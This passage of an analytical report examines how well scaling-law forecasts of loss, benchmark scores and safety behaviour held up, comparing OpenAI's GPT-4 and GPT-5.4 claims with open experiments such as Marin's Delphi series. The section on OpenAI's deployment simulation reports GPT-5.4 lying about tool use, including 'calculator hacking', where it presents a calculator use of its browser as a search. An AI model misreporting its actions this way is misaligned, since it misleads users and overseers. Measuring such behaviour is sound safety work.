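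| Marin's Delphi series | Final loss of a run of 10²³ FLOP | Outsiders can compute it from the run logs | Registered in advance | Outsiders can compute it from the run logs | Weights, run logs, data and code |

### OpenAI's record since 2023

In the GPT-4 report, OpenAI said it planned to register predictions of various capabilities before training large models. The data and training section of its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes the data sources, how they are filtered and the use of reinforcement learning, but contains no forecast from small runs. The corresponding section of the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) contains none either.

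The GPT-5.4 card does contain a different kind of forecast: estimates of how often the model would break OpenAI's content rules or deceive users in ordinary conversations. These estimates are part of a larger project that OpenAI researchers described in June 2026. The researchers put dated predictions for the project in a public registry, the Open Science Framework.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe a method they call deployment simulation in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, GPT-5.2, and removed identifying information. They cut each conversation off after a user message and had the unreleased GPT-5.4 write the next reply. Another model then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as harassment or lying about tool use. They used the share of bad replies as their forecast. After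 release, they applied the same checks to about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations from the second and third weeks of use.

### When OpenAI fixed the GPT-5.4 predictions

The researchers filed their first predictions on 6 March 2026 and say this was before the release. But Fortune (2026) reported that the model was already rolling out to subscribers on 5 March, the date on OpenAI's system card. Time zones might explain the mismatch, which hardly affects the test because the measurement period began a week after release.

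In a more important later change, the group made its simulation more realistic and filed new predictions on 20 April, more than six weeks after release, which it used in its main analysis. The measurement period was over by then, but Williams and colleagues state that nobody on the team looked at the results until 21 April, so the main forecasts were blind to the outcome. OpenAI's summary of the study, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), calls the predictions preregistered and doesn't mention the revision. The word is defensible, but most readers will take it to mean that the forecasts came before the launch.

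The revision affected the results. The researchers had registered two comparisons. The first compared the simulation with the assumption that each kind of misbehaviour would stay as common as it had been with GPT-5.2. The second compared it, in nine categories, with estimates based on OpenAI's existing test of difficult prompts. The table shows in how many categories the simulation did better. The p-value is the probability of an average advantage at least as large if the simulation were no better.

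| Version of the predictions | Better than assuming no change | p-value | Better than the difficult-prompt estimates | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Filed 6 March | 11 of 20 | 0.64 | 7 of 9 | 0.13 |
| Revised 20 April | 12 of 20 | 0.20 | 8 of 9 | 0.006 |
| Corrected after the results were known | 11 of 20 | 0.66 | 6 of 9 | 0.047 |

The March predictions did not clearly beat either alternative. The revised predictions clearly beat the difficult-prompt estimates, but this advantage shrank when the researchers corrected a programming error that had made those estimates too weak. They also corrected a mistyped rate that had favoured their method. They say the final result should not count as confirmation, even though its p-value is below 0.05.

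The method looks better where behaviour changed a lot. In 8 of the 11 categories whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation's forecast was more accurate than assuming no change. OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across GPT-5.4 and earlier models, whose results the researchers predicted retrospectively.

The worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, so the prediction was too low by a factor of 21. Assuming no change from GPT-5.2 would have given 11.0, which is too low by a factor of 3. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, and say they have since fixed the main suspected cause.

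In the system card published at launch, OpenAI estimated that 99.9534% of replies would comply with its harassment policy, or 46.6 violations per 100,000. The April revision, which used a more realistic simulation, lowered the estimate to 36.5. The researchers measured 63.4, so in this category the revision was less accurate than the launch estimate.

### How this differs from a forecast from small runs

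The study does some of what OpenAI promised in 2023. Its dated predictions are in a public registry, and the researchers fixed the scoring rules in advance and reported failures as well as successes. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 fell short of its HumanEval forecasts on one group of problems, but it never published the predictions themselves, though it could have put a file of predicted pass rates in a public registry just as easily.

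Outsiders still can't recompute the outcomes, because the conversations are private. As a partial substitute, the researchers ran the simulation on 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts from WildChat missed the real rates by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's own recent data. An outside group could make rough forecasts this way, but it would need OpenAI's figures to check them.

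The more basic difference is that OpenAI had already trained GPT-5.4 when it made these predictions. The researchers sampled the finished model's replies and estimated how often the same behaviour would appear among real users. They didn't train smaller models, fit a curve to compute or extrapolate to a larger run. Their forecasts can go wrong if users change what they ask or the simulated tools behave unrealistically. In 2023 OpenAI had proposed registering predictions of a model's capabilities before training it, when the company could still change the design or decide against the run.

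## Open experiments that tested predictions of loss

Marin's forecast for its Delphi series is the closest public counterpart to OpenAI's loss forecast. Like OpenAI, Marin fitted a curve to small training runs, predicted the final loss of a much larger model and compared the prediction with the result. Marin also published the runs, the data and the code, so Delphi is far better evidence that such forecasts can work. Other open experiments have also predicted loss successfully, and some show how easily the method fails.

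### The Delphi forecast

Delphi models are transformers, the standard design for language models, trained on a public mixture of web text, code and mathematics. A set of rules, whose constants Marin publishes, turns each compute budget into a full configuration. One rule multiplies the learning rate by (T₀/T)^0.3, where T is the number of training tokens and T₀ is 2.5 billion. By this rule alone, a run on 7 billion tokens would use about 74% of the reference learning rate, and a run on 628 billion about 19%. The optimizer, AdamH, keeps the overall size of each main weight matrix at its starting value, which removes the need for weight decay, a setting developers would otherwise have to tune.

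For the smaller runs, Marin trained models of several sizes with the same compute to see which size gave the lowest loss. Some of these models are far from the best size. The one with 6.7 billion parameters was trained on about one token per parameter, while the largest Delphi model was trained on about 25. Li and Liu, who reused the data, report that the fit includes 81 runs of up to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Marin left out seven larger runs, which used 10²¹, 10²² or 10²³ FLOP. Some of these differed only in their random seed.

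Marin's *About Delphi* describes the largest model, which has 24.96 billion parameters and trained on 628 billion tokens. By the usual approximation, that took 9.4 × 10²² FLOP. Marin had registered a forecast of the final loss in advance, and it was within 0.2% of the result. (Marin also forecast benchmark scores, which is a different kind of test.)

### What "300 times" compares

Marin describes how far this forecast extrapolated in two ways. The title of its write-up, *Scaling Laws That Extrapolate 300× Past the Fit*, suggests a comparison with the largest run in the fit. But the model cards describe the forecast as "using 300× less compute than the training run itself", which sounds like a comparison with all the small runs together.

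Marin's target run used 10²³ FLOP, 333 times the 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP of the largest fitted run. The fitted runs together must have used considerably more than 1/300 of the target's compute, because finding the best model size at a given level of compute takes at least three models. Three at the top level would already use 9 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or about 1/110 of the target. Marin also did 3,737 runs to tune the optimizer's settings. The forecast still took much less compute than the target run.

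Another open experiment had the same headline number, but it compared the large run's compute with that of all the small runs combined. The experiment studied overtraining, in which a small model learns from far more text than is optimal for its compute. The researchers used small runs totaling 2.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to accurately predict the loss of a model with 1.4 billion parameters trained on 900 billion tokens. That model took about 7.6 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 315 times the total. Its extrapolation ratio must be higher than 315, because that ratio uses only the largest fitted run, which took less compute than all the small runs together. The experiment also shows that a forecast can be for a model that isn't the best size for its compute, as long as the formula has separate terms for parameters and data.

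### How much of Delphi's accuracy came from the data

An error of 0.2% on a loss of about 2.3 nats would be roughly 0.005 nats. Li and Liu report a larger average error, 0.018 nats, across all seven held-out runs. The forecast for the largest run was probably more accurate than most of the others, even though errors should tend to grow the further a forecast extrapolates. Some of that accuracy was probably luck, so the average error, which is still small, is a better guide to what to expect from Marin's method.

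When Li and Liu refitted the same small runs with the Chinchilla formula, which Hoffmann and colleagues popularised, the average error rose about eightfold, to 0.149 nats. The forecast therefore depended a good deal on how Marin fitted a curve to the small runs, as well as on the runs themselves.

Mlodozeniec and Frei reached a similar conclusion from Delphi and three other sets of runs, where equally good fits gave widely different predictions at 300 times the largest compute. They also found that the standard fitting procedure's error was between 2% and 180% above the lowest possible, depending on the dataset. On the Llama 3 runs, a search from 32 starting points found a better fit than one from 3,125, because the larger set didn't include the useful starting points of the smaller one.

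These findings are consistent with Marin's success. Many curves fit the small runs about equally well, and Marin chose one that turned out to be right. With so many curves to choose from, Marin made its result much more convincing by registering its prediction in advance.

### A forecast that the large model beat

Marin registered another forecast in spring 2026, for a mixture-of-experts model with 129 billion parameters, 16 billion of them active for each token. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) gives the predicted loss as 2.252. According to a one-line summary of Percy Liang's post on Backlist, a site that ranks posts, Marin beat the forecast, but the summary does not give the final loss.

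A final loss below the forecast is good for the model, but it is still a forecasting error. Against Marin's forecast of 2.252, a final loss of 2.23 would be as large an error as one of 2.274, about 1% in either case. An unexpectedly low loss may mean that the fitted floor was too high, that the developer improved the recipe after the small runs, or that some of the test text got into the training data. If every result below the forecast counted as a success, a developer could succeed every time by predicting a high loss. Without the final value, the forecast shows that Marin was willing to commit itself publicly, but not how accurate the forecast was.

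It would also help to know how many forecasts Marin has made. Marin's *Selected Experiment Reports* links experiments to public discussions and logs, and includes ideas that did not work. One entry concludes that a method for transferring settings between model sizes was "not worth it". The list has no entry for Delphi or the 2.252 forecast. It includes an earlier project to predict the performance of Tootsie, a model with 8 billion parameters, from scaling laws, but gives no conclusion for it. The list also doesn't give a success rate for Marin's forecasts. An outsider could try to work one out from Marin's public records, which is impossible with OpenAI's.

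### How much early results help

OpenAI says it forecast GPT-4's loss without using any partial results from the model's training run. Li and Liu's work on Marin's current large model, which has 535 billion parameters, gives an idea of how much harder it is to forecast loss without them.

Marin's official scaling law for this model extrapolates from four smaller runs. Over 14 measurements, the last 14.6% of the way through training, its average error was 0.058 nats. Li and Liu's frozen forecast used the same four runs and five early measurements from the large run, and its average error was 0.022 nats. Without the early measurements, the error rose to 0.079 nats, worse than Marin's law, so the forecast's advantage came from using data from the start of the run. The run was then marked as crashed in the public log at about 15%, so neither forecast had yet been tested against a final loss.

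Li and Liu also gave their method the first 20% of each of Delphi's seven large runs, which reduced its average error over the rest of training by 56%.

*Universal scaling law* (2026) contains a forecast of this easier kind for a much larger model, Microsoft's 2.8-trillion-parameter MAI-Base-2. The researchers fitted a formula to the training curves of Microsoft's smaller models and to the first 3 of 95 published measurements from MAI-Base-2. They report extrapolating about 130 times in compute and predicting the final loss to within 0.3%. But Microsoft's published curve starts about a fifth of the way through the run, and the last of the three measurements falls shortly before 23%, so the full run was only a little more than four times as long as the run up to that point. The test is also a backtest, since Microsoft had already published the result.

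An error of 0.3% in predicted loss can correspond to a much larger error in compute. Microsoft's formula for final loss is L(C) = 0.696 + 0.428 (C/10²²)^(−0.177). At 10²⁵ FLOP, for example, it gives a loss of 0.82, of which only 0.13 is reducible. An error of 0.3% in the total would then be about 2% of the reducible loss, equivalent to about 11% of the compute. That is accurate enough for most planning, but not for choosing between two designs that differ by 5% in efficiency.

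### A test outside language

*Predict before you train* tested a forecast that used no early results from the large runs. The researchers, who are physicists, trained models to classify jets, which are sprays of particles from high-energy collisions. For each of 136 combinations of compute and model size, they tried several learning rates and random seeds and kept the best run. They fitted a formula with separate terms for parameters and data, then trained five larger models.

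| Parameters | Compute relative to the largest fitted run | Predicted loss | Measured loss | Error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 million | 5 | 0.7807 | 0.7859 | −0.66% |
| 35 million | 10 | 0.7732 | 0.7706 | +0.34% |
| 67 million | 19 | 0.7678 | 0.7675 | +0.04% |
| 126 million | 37 | 0.7633 | 0.7634 | −0.02% |
| 397 million | 113 | 0.7567 | 0.7583 | −0.22% |

The average error is 0.26%, and the worst forecast is for the model closest to the fitted runs. However, the measured losses cover a very narrow range. All five models trained on the same number of jets, and the largest model's loss was only 0.028 below the smallest's. A 1% error would be more than a quarter of that difference. The formula predicted that loss would fall by 0.0165 between 35 million and 397 million parameters, but it fell by 0.0123. So the researchers predicted the level of the loss very well but overestimated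 the benefit of a larger model by about a third, and that benefit matters more to someone deciding whether to pay for the larger model.

The forecast worked even though the researchers could not determine the irreducible loss. The fit put it at almost zero, but values up to about 0.2 fitted nearly as well. The choice made little difference because loss falls so slowly as data grow. If the irreducible loss is 0.2 and the curve keeps the same height and slope at a typical small run, the forecast for the large runs rises by only about 0.006, or 0.8%. A developer can therefore predict loss well over a limited distance without knowing the irreducible loss, and an accurate forecast does not prove that the fitted value is right.

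### Why so many small runs mislead

Marin's 3,737 tuning runs may explain much of its success. They cover 24 combinations of model width, batch size and number of training tokens, or about 156 runs per combination. Lourie and colleagues got an imprecise law with 64 settings per model size and an accurate one with 256, so Marin's number falls between the two.

Their data also show why trying a handful of settings is not enough. For models with 4 million parameters, only 7.9% of randomly chosen settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss. Four random tries therefore have a 28% chance of including one such setting, and 16 tries have a 73% chance. At 134 million parameters the share is 28.1%, so four tries are enough about 73% of the time. A developer who tries four settings at every size will usually tune the small models poorly, which makes the curve too steep.

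Other choices mattered less. Lourie and colleagues counted parameters in six ways and got a reasonable law each time. Lowering the learning rate towards the end of training made a bigger difference, cutting the squared error of the forecast by 98%, but the law was recognisable even without it.

Good tuning still didn't make distant forecasts reliable. The group compared two designs that differ in where the model normalises its internal values. When they fitted a separate irreducible loss for each design, the curves implied that the first would eventually perform better. When they assumed the same irreducible loss for both, the second stayed ahead. They found the second design better near the data, where the curves are most reliable. But a developer who relied on the distant forecast could have chosen either design, depending on an assumption about irreducible loss that the small runs could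 not test.

### Too few terms, or too many

The accuracy of a prediction can depend as much on the choice of formula as on the small training runs. Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier*, tested this on Pythia, a public series of language models. They fitted curves to the five smallest models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and predicted the loss of the three largest, with up to 12 billion, on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. The last column of the table shows results from the same experiment on Pythia models trained on text without duplicates.

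| Coefficients in the formula | Error on the five small models | Error on the larger models | Error on the larger models, text without duplicates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 (no floor) | 4.7% | 22.0% | 22.1% |
| 3 (with a floor) | 2.7% | 5.9% | 10.2% |
| 5 | 2.1% | 33.4% | 23.3% |

The formula without a floor predicted a loss 0.50 nats too low for the largest model, the same mistake as in the first row of the worked example in the opening section. Adding a floor removed most of that error. The five-coefficient formula has further terms for bends in the curve, but these terms look nearly alike over such a short range of sizes. Small irregularities in the data then produce large coefficients that cancel out near the small models but not at larger sizes. Choosing the formula that best fit the small models would have given the worst forecast on the standard Pythia series.

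This supports OpenAI's choice of a three-coefficient formula for GPT-4's loss. Zhao and Ren also recommend a wide range of small runs over many runs close together, and OpenAI's runs spanned about six powers of ten in compute. But a wide range helps separate the floor from the exponent only if the smallest models are well tuned. Those models are the hardest to tune, and OpenAI does not say how it tuned them.

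The best formula in this test was off by 5.9%, although the largest model was less than nine times the size of the largest one used to fit the formula. Marin predicted loss far more accurately while extrapolating much further. It used 81 runs instead of five, a recipe designed for extrapolation, and a broader measure of loss than loss on the last words of passages.

Pythia may be closer to the models behind a typical published scaling law. According to Lourie and colleagues, a 2025 survey by Li and colleagues found that many published laws were hard to reproduce and that those based on models of 100 million parameters or fewer were unreliable. Lourie and colleagues are more optimistic because they found accurate laws in models of that size. Both results can be true if most researchers tune their small models too little. But Lourie's group tested its laws only on models up to eight times as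 large as the largest one used for fitting, which is about 64 times the compute if data grow in proportion. That isn't enough to show that well-tuned small models can support a forecast across a 10,000-fold increase in compute.

### From 333 to 10,000

The table sets the open tests that have a stated error beside OpenAI's claim.

| Test | Extrapolation ratio | Used early results from the large run | Error in loss |
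| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia, three coefficients | About 9 | No | 5.9% to 10.2% on average |
| Particle physics | 5 to 113 | No | At most 0.66% |
| MAI-Base-2 | About 130 | Yes | At most 0.3% at the end of training |
| Delphi, largest run | 333 | No | Within 0.2% |
| GPT-4 | About 10,000 | No, according to OpenAI | No figure |

OpenAI's ratio of final-run compute to largest small-run compute is 30 times Delphi's. OpenAI's and Marin's largest small runs may have been similar in size, since a ten-thousandth of the minimum estimate for GPT-4's compute is 3.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP. If so, both developers extrapolated from about the same amount of compute, but OpenAI had to extend its curve 30 times further.

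If only the exponent is wrong, a 5% error in the reducible loss at a ratio of 333 grows to about 8% at 10,000, which many developers could accept. But an error in the loss floor can go unnoticed at 333, as it did at 113 in the particle physics study, and then account for most of the prediction error at 10,000.

Delphi also came more than three years after GPT-4, and Marin used methods for adapting training settings to larger models that OpenAI may not have had in 2022. But OpenAI could probably afford more small runs. Marin's result makes it reasonable to believe that a well-funded developer could have made the forecast OpenAI describes. OpenAI's graph can't show whether its own forecast was as accurate, because GPT-4's dot is large enough to hide a miss of 0.05 bits. Such a miss would be about 4% of the model's loss, or some 20 times Delphi's error.

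## Open experiments that tested predictions of coding and benchmark scores

Predicting a model's loss doesn't tell a developer what the model will be able to do. Loss falls whenever the model predicts a token slightly better, but a program either passes a coding test or fails it. Suppose a correct answer has 50 tokens and the model must get every one right. If it gives each correct token a probability of 90%, it solves the problem 0.5% of the time. At 95% the pass rate is 8%, and at 99% it is 61%. From 90% to 99%, the average loss on these tokens falls by only about 0.1 nats.

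The example also suggests how a formula like OpenAI's might arise. The negative logarithm of the pass rate is the sum of the losses on the 50 tokens. If each loss falls towards zero as the same power of model size, their sum does too. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) use this reasoning in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* to derive a formula much like OpenAI's. They have to assume that one correct answer is far more likely than any other, that all its tokens improve at the same rate and that none has an irreducible loss.

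Small errors in predicted loss also add up over a long answer. Marin's loss forecast for its largest Delphi model was off by roughly 0.005 nats per token. An error of that size on every token would change the pass rate by a factor of 1.28 for a 50-token answer and 2.7 for a 200-token answer.

### Two ways to average pass rates

Suppose a model solves one of a test's two problems in 90% of its attempts and the other in 1%. OpenAI's measure, the negative of the mean log pass rate, is the average of −log 0.9 and −log 0.01, which is 2.36. Averaging the pass rates first gives 45.5%, and the negative log of that is 0.79.

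People usually quote the 45.5% score. A forecast of 2.36 on OpenAI's measure implies a score of at least 9.5%, because a geometric average is never higher than an ordinary one, but it doesn't narrow the score down much further. Two problems would give 2.36 if their pass rates were both 9.5%, or if they were 100% and 0.9%, where the ordinary score is about 50%.

The two measures are closer when the problems are about equally hard. For pass rates of 40% and 60%, they are 0.71 and 0.69. OpenAI sorted HumanEval into groups of similar difficulty, so its forecasts were more informative about ordinary scores than a single forecast for the whole test would have been. OpenAI would still have needed good forecasts for all six groups to predict the overall score, along with an estimate for the 15 problems it left out, which could change that score by up to 9 points.

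### Problems that small models never solve

OpenAI used only problems that every model in the fit solved at least once. The pass rates Hu and colleagues give for two HumanEval problems show what such a rule removes.

| Model size (parameters) | Easy problem | Hard problem |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.03 billion | 0.4% | 0 |
| 0.1 billion | 5.1% | 0 |
| 0.2 billion | 35.1% | 0 |
| 0.5 billion | 36.3% | 0.06% |
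| 0.9 billion | 56.8% | 0.19% |
| 1.5 billion | 79.7% | 0.81% |

Using all six models would require dropping the hard problem, although its pass rate rises 13-fold between the 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameter models. The rule keeps only problems on which small models already make measurable progress, so it drops those on which progress starts late. A developer could still learn little from an accurate forecast for the remaining problems about what only the large model will be able to solve. Hu and colleagues avoid dropping such late-starting problems by estimating their pass rates from the model's loss on a correct solution.

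Hard problems can also determine the shape of a scaling curve. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, studied models making many attempts at each of 128 mathematics problems. On any single problem, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts. But the negative logarithm of the average success rate falls more slowly, as a power law, because a small share of the problems have tiny pass rates and stay unsolved through many attempts. The researchers prove that the power law depends on having enough such problems, so removing them would change the type of curve as well as its level. Their result concerns the number of attempts, not training compute, but it is a good reason to distrust a formula tested only on a selected set of problems.

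Even the average over the remaining problems may not follow a single power law. Suppose two problems each follow OpenAI's formula exactly, with exponents of 0.1 and 0.3, and the large model's negative log pass rates on them are 0.2 and 0.05. Their average is 1.98 at a millionth of the large model's compute and 0.40 at a thousandth. A power law through those two points predicts 0.08 for the large model, a geometric mean pass rate of 92%. The true average is 0.125, or 88%. The faster-improving problem makes the average fall steeply at first, but most of the large model's remaining error comes from the slower one. Hu and colleagues prove the same thing about tasks with several steps, where improvement slows as the hardest step becomes the limit. This may be another reason GPT-4 fell short of OpenAI's forecast for the easiest group.

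### A backtest on mathematics problems

Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) ran the closest open test of OpenAI's formula over a long range of compute in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*. They used Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters and took eight checkpoints (copies saved during training) at each size, leaving out some abnormal ones. The checkpoints span about five powers of ten in compute. They tested the models on 128 random problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, and 128 from MATH, a set of competition math problems.

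They adapted OpenAI's formula in two ways:

−log(mean pass rate) = E₀ + C₀ · C^(−α)

They took the logarithm after averaging over the problems, so their formula predicts the ordinary score, and they added a floor, E₀. They also fitted the formula to the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts, for k up to 10,000. For GSM8K, the fitted floor fell from about 2 to almost zero as k rose. A floor of 2 would limit the pass rate to about 14%, however much compute was used.

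For the backtest, the researchers tried to predict the performance of the checkpoint that used the most compute, the fully trained 12-billion-parameter model (2.16 × 10²² FLOP). They fitted the formula to checkpoints below a compute limit, extended the curve to the target, and repeated this with higher limits. On GSM8K with 1 or 100 attempts, the forecasts became reliable only when the fit included checkpoints within about two orders of magnitude of the target's compute. With 10,000 attempts, it had to include checkpoints within about one and a half orders of magnitude. When the fit included only checkpoints with less compute, the error grew and the fitted coefficients were unreliable.

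Even the reliable forecasts were off by about 10% in the negative log pass rate. For a true pass rate of 5%, an error of that size gives a forecast of 3.7% or 6.7%. For a true pass rate of 67%, GPT-4's HumanEval score, the forecast would be 64% or 70%.

Schaeffer and colleagues tried two other approaches. A formula with separate terms for parameters and tokens fitted the models trained with less compute better, but didn't predict the target any better. A formula based on the probability that a model assigns to a reference solution had much more stable coefficients, which hardly changed when the fit used only models trained with 100,000 times less compute than the target. Its forecasts were about as accurate as the others. But a developer can measure that probability only after training a model, so it would first have to forecast the probability for the large model.

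OpenAI's HumanEval forecast covered at least three orders of magnitude, one more than this backtest could support. That doesn't refute OpenAI's claim, because the two studies used different methods. Schaeffer and colleagues predicted the log of the mean, while OpenAI predicted the mean of the logs, and they used an older family of models and different tasks. They drew their problems at random, while OpenAI selected problems and grouped them by difficulty. Schaeffer and colleagues say future work should test that selection.

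The results also varied by task. On MATH, the exponent of the compute formula was stable over three orders of magnitude. This suggests that two orders of magnitude is not a general limit, although a stable exponent doesn't guarantee an accurate forecast. The researchers do not know why the two tests differ.

### An early attempt at HumanEval

Hu and colleagues published the first open attempt to reproduce this kind of forecast in October 2023, seven months after the GPT-4 report. They trained two series of models with 0.03 to 2.4 billion parameters, one on code and the other on code and text. They then predicted the largest model's scores from those of the six smaller ones.

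Small models rarely solve anything, so the group measured their very low pass rates with a method called PassUntil. It samples answers to a problem until one or two are correct, then divides the number of correct answers by the number of samples. For HumanEval they stopped at 10,000 samples if the model still hadn't succeeded. They made one forecast by fitting a curve to the average score and another by fitting a curve to each problem and adding up the results.

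| Test | Actual score | Curve for the average | Curve for each problem |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HumanEval, code models | 5.99% | 6.55% (9% too high) | 5.987% (0.05% too low) |
| HumanEval, code and text models | 4.28% | 5.19% (21% too high) | 4.40% (3% too high) |
| Date Understanding | 0.35% | 0.38% (9% too high) | 0.35% (2% too high) |
| Emoji Movie | 0.26% | 0.24% (9% too low) | 0.31% (19% too high) |

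The percentages in brackets are relative errors. The abstract mentions only the best result, 0.05%, which must be due in large part to luck, because with so few correct answers for each problem the measured score is probably uncertain by much more than that. Together, the eight forecasts show that the method works fairly well when extrapolating a short distance, and that separate curves usually help.

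Hu and colleagues extrapolated only a very short distance, to a 2.4-billion-parameter model that, by the usual approximation, took about 2.5 times as much compute as the largest model in the fit. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's loss from runs that used less than 1/10,000 of its compute, a figure that Hu and colleagues wrongly apply to the forecast of task performance. OpenAI's HumanEval forecast spanned a smaller compute ratio, but it was still at least 400 times that of Hu's group.

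The group also found tasks that their formula could not describe. On five of eight tasks that require a model to pick up an unusual pattern from a few examples, performance improved faster and faster as the models grew. A curve fitted to the small models' results would underestimate the large model's performance. A more flexible formula could describe these curves afterwards, but the researchers do not claim to have predicted them.

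### Predicting scores in two steps

In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested a two-step method like the one Meta used for Llama 3. They applied it to two open models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

They trained 16 small models, in four sizes from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, each on four different amounts of data. Their first step predicts a model's loss on the correct answers, using separate terms for parameters and tokens:

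L(N, D) = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other symbols are coefficients to fit. The second step converts this loss into accuracy with an S-shaped curve. All 16 small models together took 5.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than 1% of the compute for the two large ones. The extrapolation ratios, which compare each large model's compute with that of the largest small run alone, are about 80 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 200 for the 13-billion one.

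The forecasts for both models were within 2 percentage points on four of the eight tests, including MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, and HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most sensible continuation of a passage. Over all eight tests, the average errors for the two models were 3.8 and 4.2 points. ARC-Challenge, the test Meta used for its Llama 3 forecast, was the hardest to predict, and the method underestimated both models' accuracy by about 17% of its value. Using loss on ordinary web text as the intermediate quantity cut this error to 1.4% for the 7-billion-parameter model, but made the MMLU forecasts worse. A developer making a real forecast would have to choose a method for each test before knowing which one was more accurate.

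Bhagia and colleagues found that tests on which a small model's loss fluctuated a lot near the end of training tended to have larger forecast errors, with a correlation of 0.82. They left two such tests out of their main set of eight because the results were too noisy. They also scored models by which answer they assigned the highest probability, instead of asking them to name a letter such as A or B, because models can't answer by letter until they have several billion parameters. The resulting MMLU scores are not directly comparable with scores from the letter format.

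Marin forecast Delphi's scores on MMLU, HumanEval and GSM8K in two steps. It first predicted the log-probabilities of the answer choices on MMLU, and the loss on HumanEval and GSM8K, which require written answers. It then converted these predictions into scores using an S-shaped curve fitted to models from outside the Delphi series. This second step is an observational scaling law, an approach that *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) proposed for studying scaling with about 100 public models instead of new training runs.

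Marin had to use outside models because its own small ones provided almost no information about scores. According to Marin, scores stay near chance below about 10²¹ FLOP, even while the underlying probabilities improve smoothly. The largest run in the Delphi fit took 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Marin therefore had to assume that probabilities translate into correct answers at the same rate in Delphi models as in other developers' models, which were trained on different data. The model card gives no error for the three benchmark forecasts, so they are much weaker evidence than the loss result.

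### Predicting scores directly

In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (December 2025), Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues at Apple argue that the intermediate step does more harm than good. They used 130 training runs, with models of up to 17 billion parameters. After adjusting multiple-choice scores for guessing, they fitted a power law without a floor directly to the negative logarithm of accuracy. Like Schaeffer's group, they took the log of the mean, so they predicted ordinary scores.

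They fitted the curve to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and tested it on models with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error over 12 benchmarks was 2.0 percentage points. The error was 1.7 points (5% of the score) on HumanEval and 5.6 points (10%) on GSM8K. In a separate comparison, the direct method had an average relative error of 2%, while two versions of the two-step method had errors of more than 6%. The two-step curves often fitted the smaller models better, but errors in the first step carried over into the second.

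Bhagia's group found the opposite. When they predicted accuracy directly from parameters and tokens, their average error was over 30 points. The groups used different formulas, but the range of models probably matters too. Krajewski's group had runs close to the target in compute and left out any that scored less than 5 points above chance. Bhagia's group extrapolated by a factor of 80 to 200 from models that were still weak on many tests. A direct fit needs small models whose scores already show a trend, and without them the two-step method may be the only option.

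Krajewski and colleagues write that extrapolation is reliable only above some level of compute, which differs between tasks. The level also depends on the training data. When they trained models on ordinary web text without added code or mathematics, scores on coding and mathematics tests stayed at chance, so there was no trend to extrapolate.

This helps OpenAI's case somewhat. A thousandth of the minimum estimate for GPT-4's compute is 3.6 × 10²¹ FLOP, so the largest of OpenAI's small models may have been strong enough to solve many HumanEval problems. In the Pythia backtest, models trained with a thousandth of the target's compute used only about 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Predictions from those models may have failed partly because the models were so weak, and not only because the target used a thousand times more compute.

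The table compares the open tests with OpenAI's claim.

| Test | Predicted quantity | Extrapolation ratio | Error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hu and colleagues | Pass rates on HumanEval and two other tests | 2.5 | 0.05% to 21% of the score |
| Krajewski and colleagues | Scores on 12 benchmarks | Up to 6.7 | 2.0 points on average; 1.7 on HumanEval |
| Schaeffer and colleagues | Pass rate on GSM8K | Reliable up to about 100 | About 10% of the negative log pass rate |
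| Bhagia and colleagues | Accuracy on eight multiple-choice tests | About 80 and 200 | About 4 points on average |
| Delphi | Scores on MMLU, HumanEval and GSM8K | 333 for the first step | No figure in the model card |
| GPT-4 | Mean log pass rate on groups of HumanEval problems | At least 1,000 | No figure |

None of the open tests with a stated error predicted coding scores at more than 6.7 times the compute of the runs used to make the prediction. OpenAI's forecast could have been as good as the company says, but it extrapolated over a much larger increase in compute than these tests did.

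All of these open forecasts also cover only models without the extra training that developers do before release, such as teaching a model to follow instructions. According to *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, that training makes the abilities of finished models vary enormously, even between teams with the same budget.

### How many tasks follow a predictable curve

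Most of the successful forecasts concern tests that researchers chose because they are popular or because small models can make progress on them. Lourie, Hu and Cho's *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) reanalysed a broader list of 46 tasks from the open experiments that had successfully predicted the loss of an overtrained 1.4-billion-parameter model. Only 18 of the tasks (39%) had scores that improved smoothly as loss fell. On the others, scores got worse, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, fluctuated too much or showed no trend.

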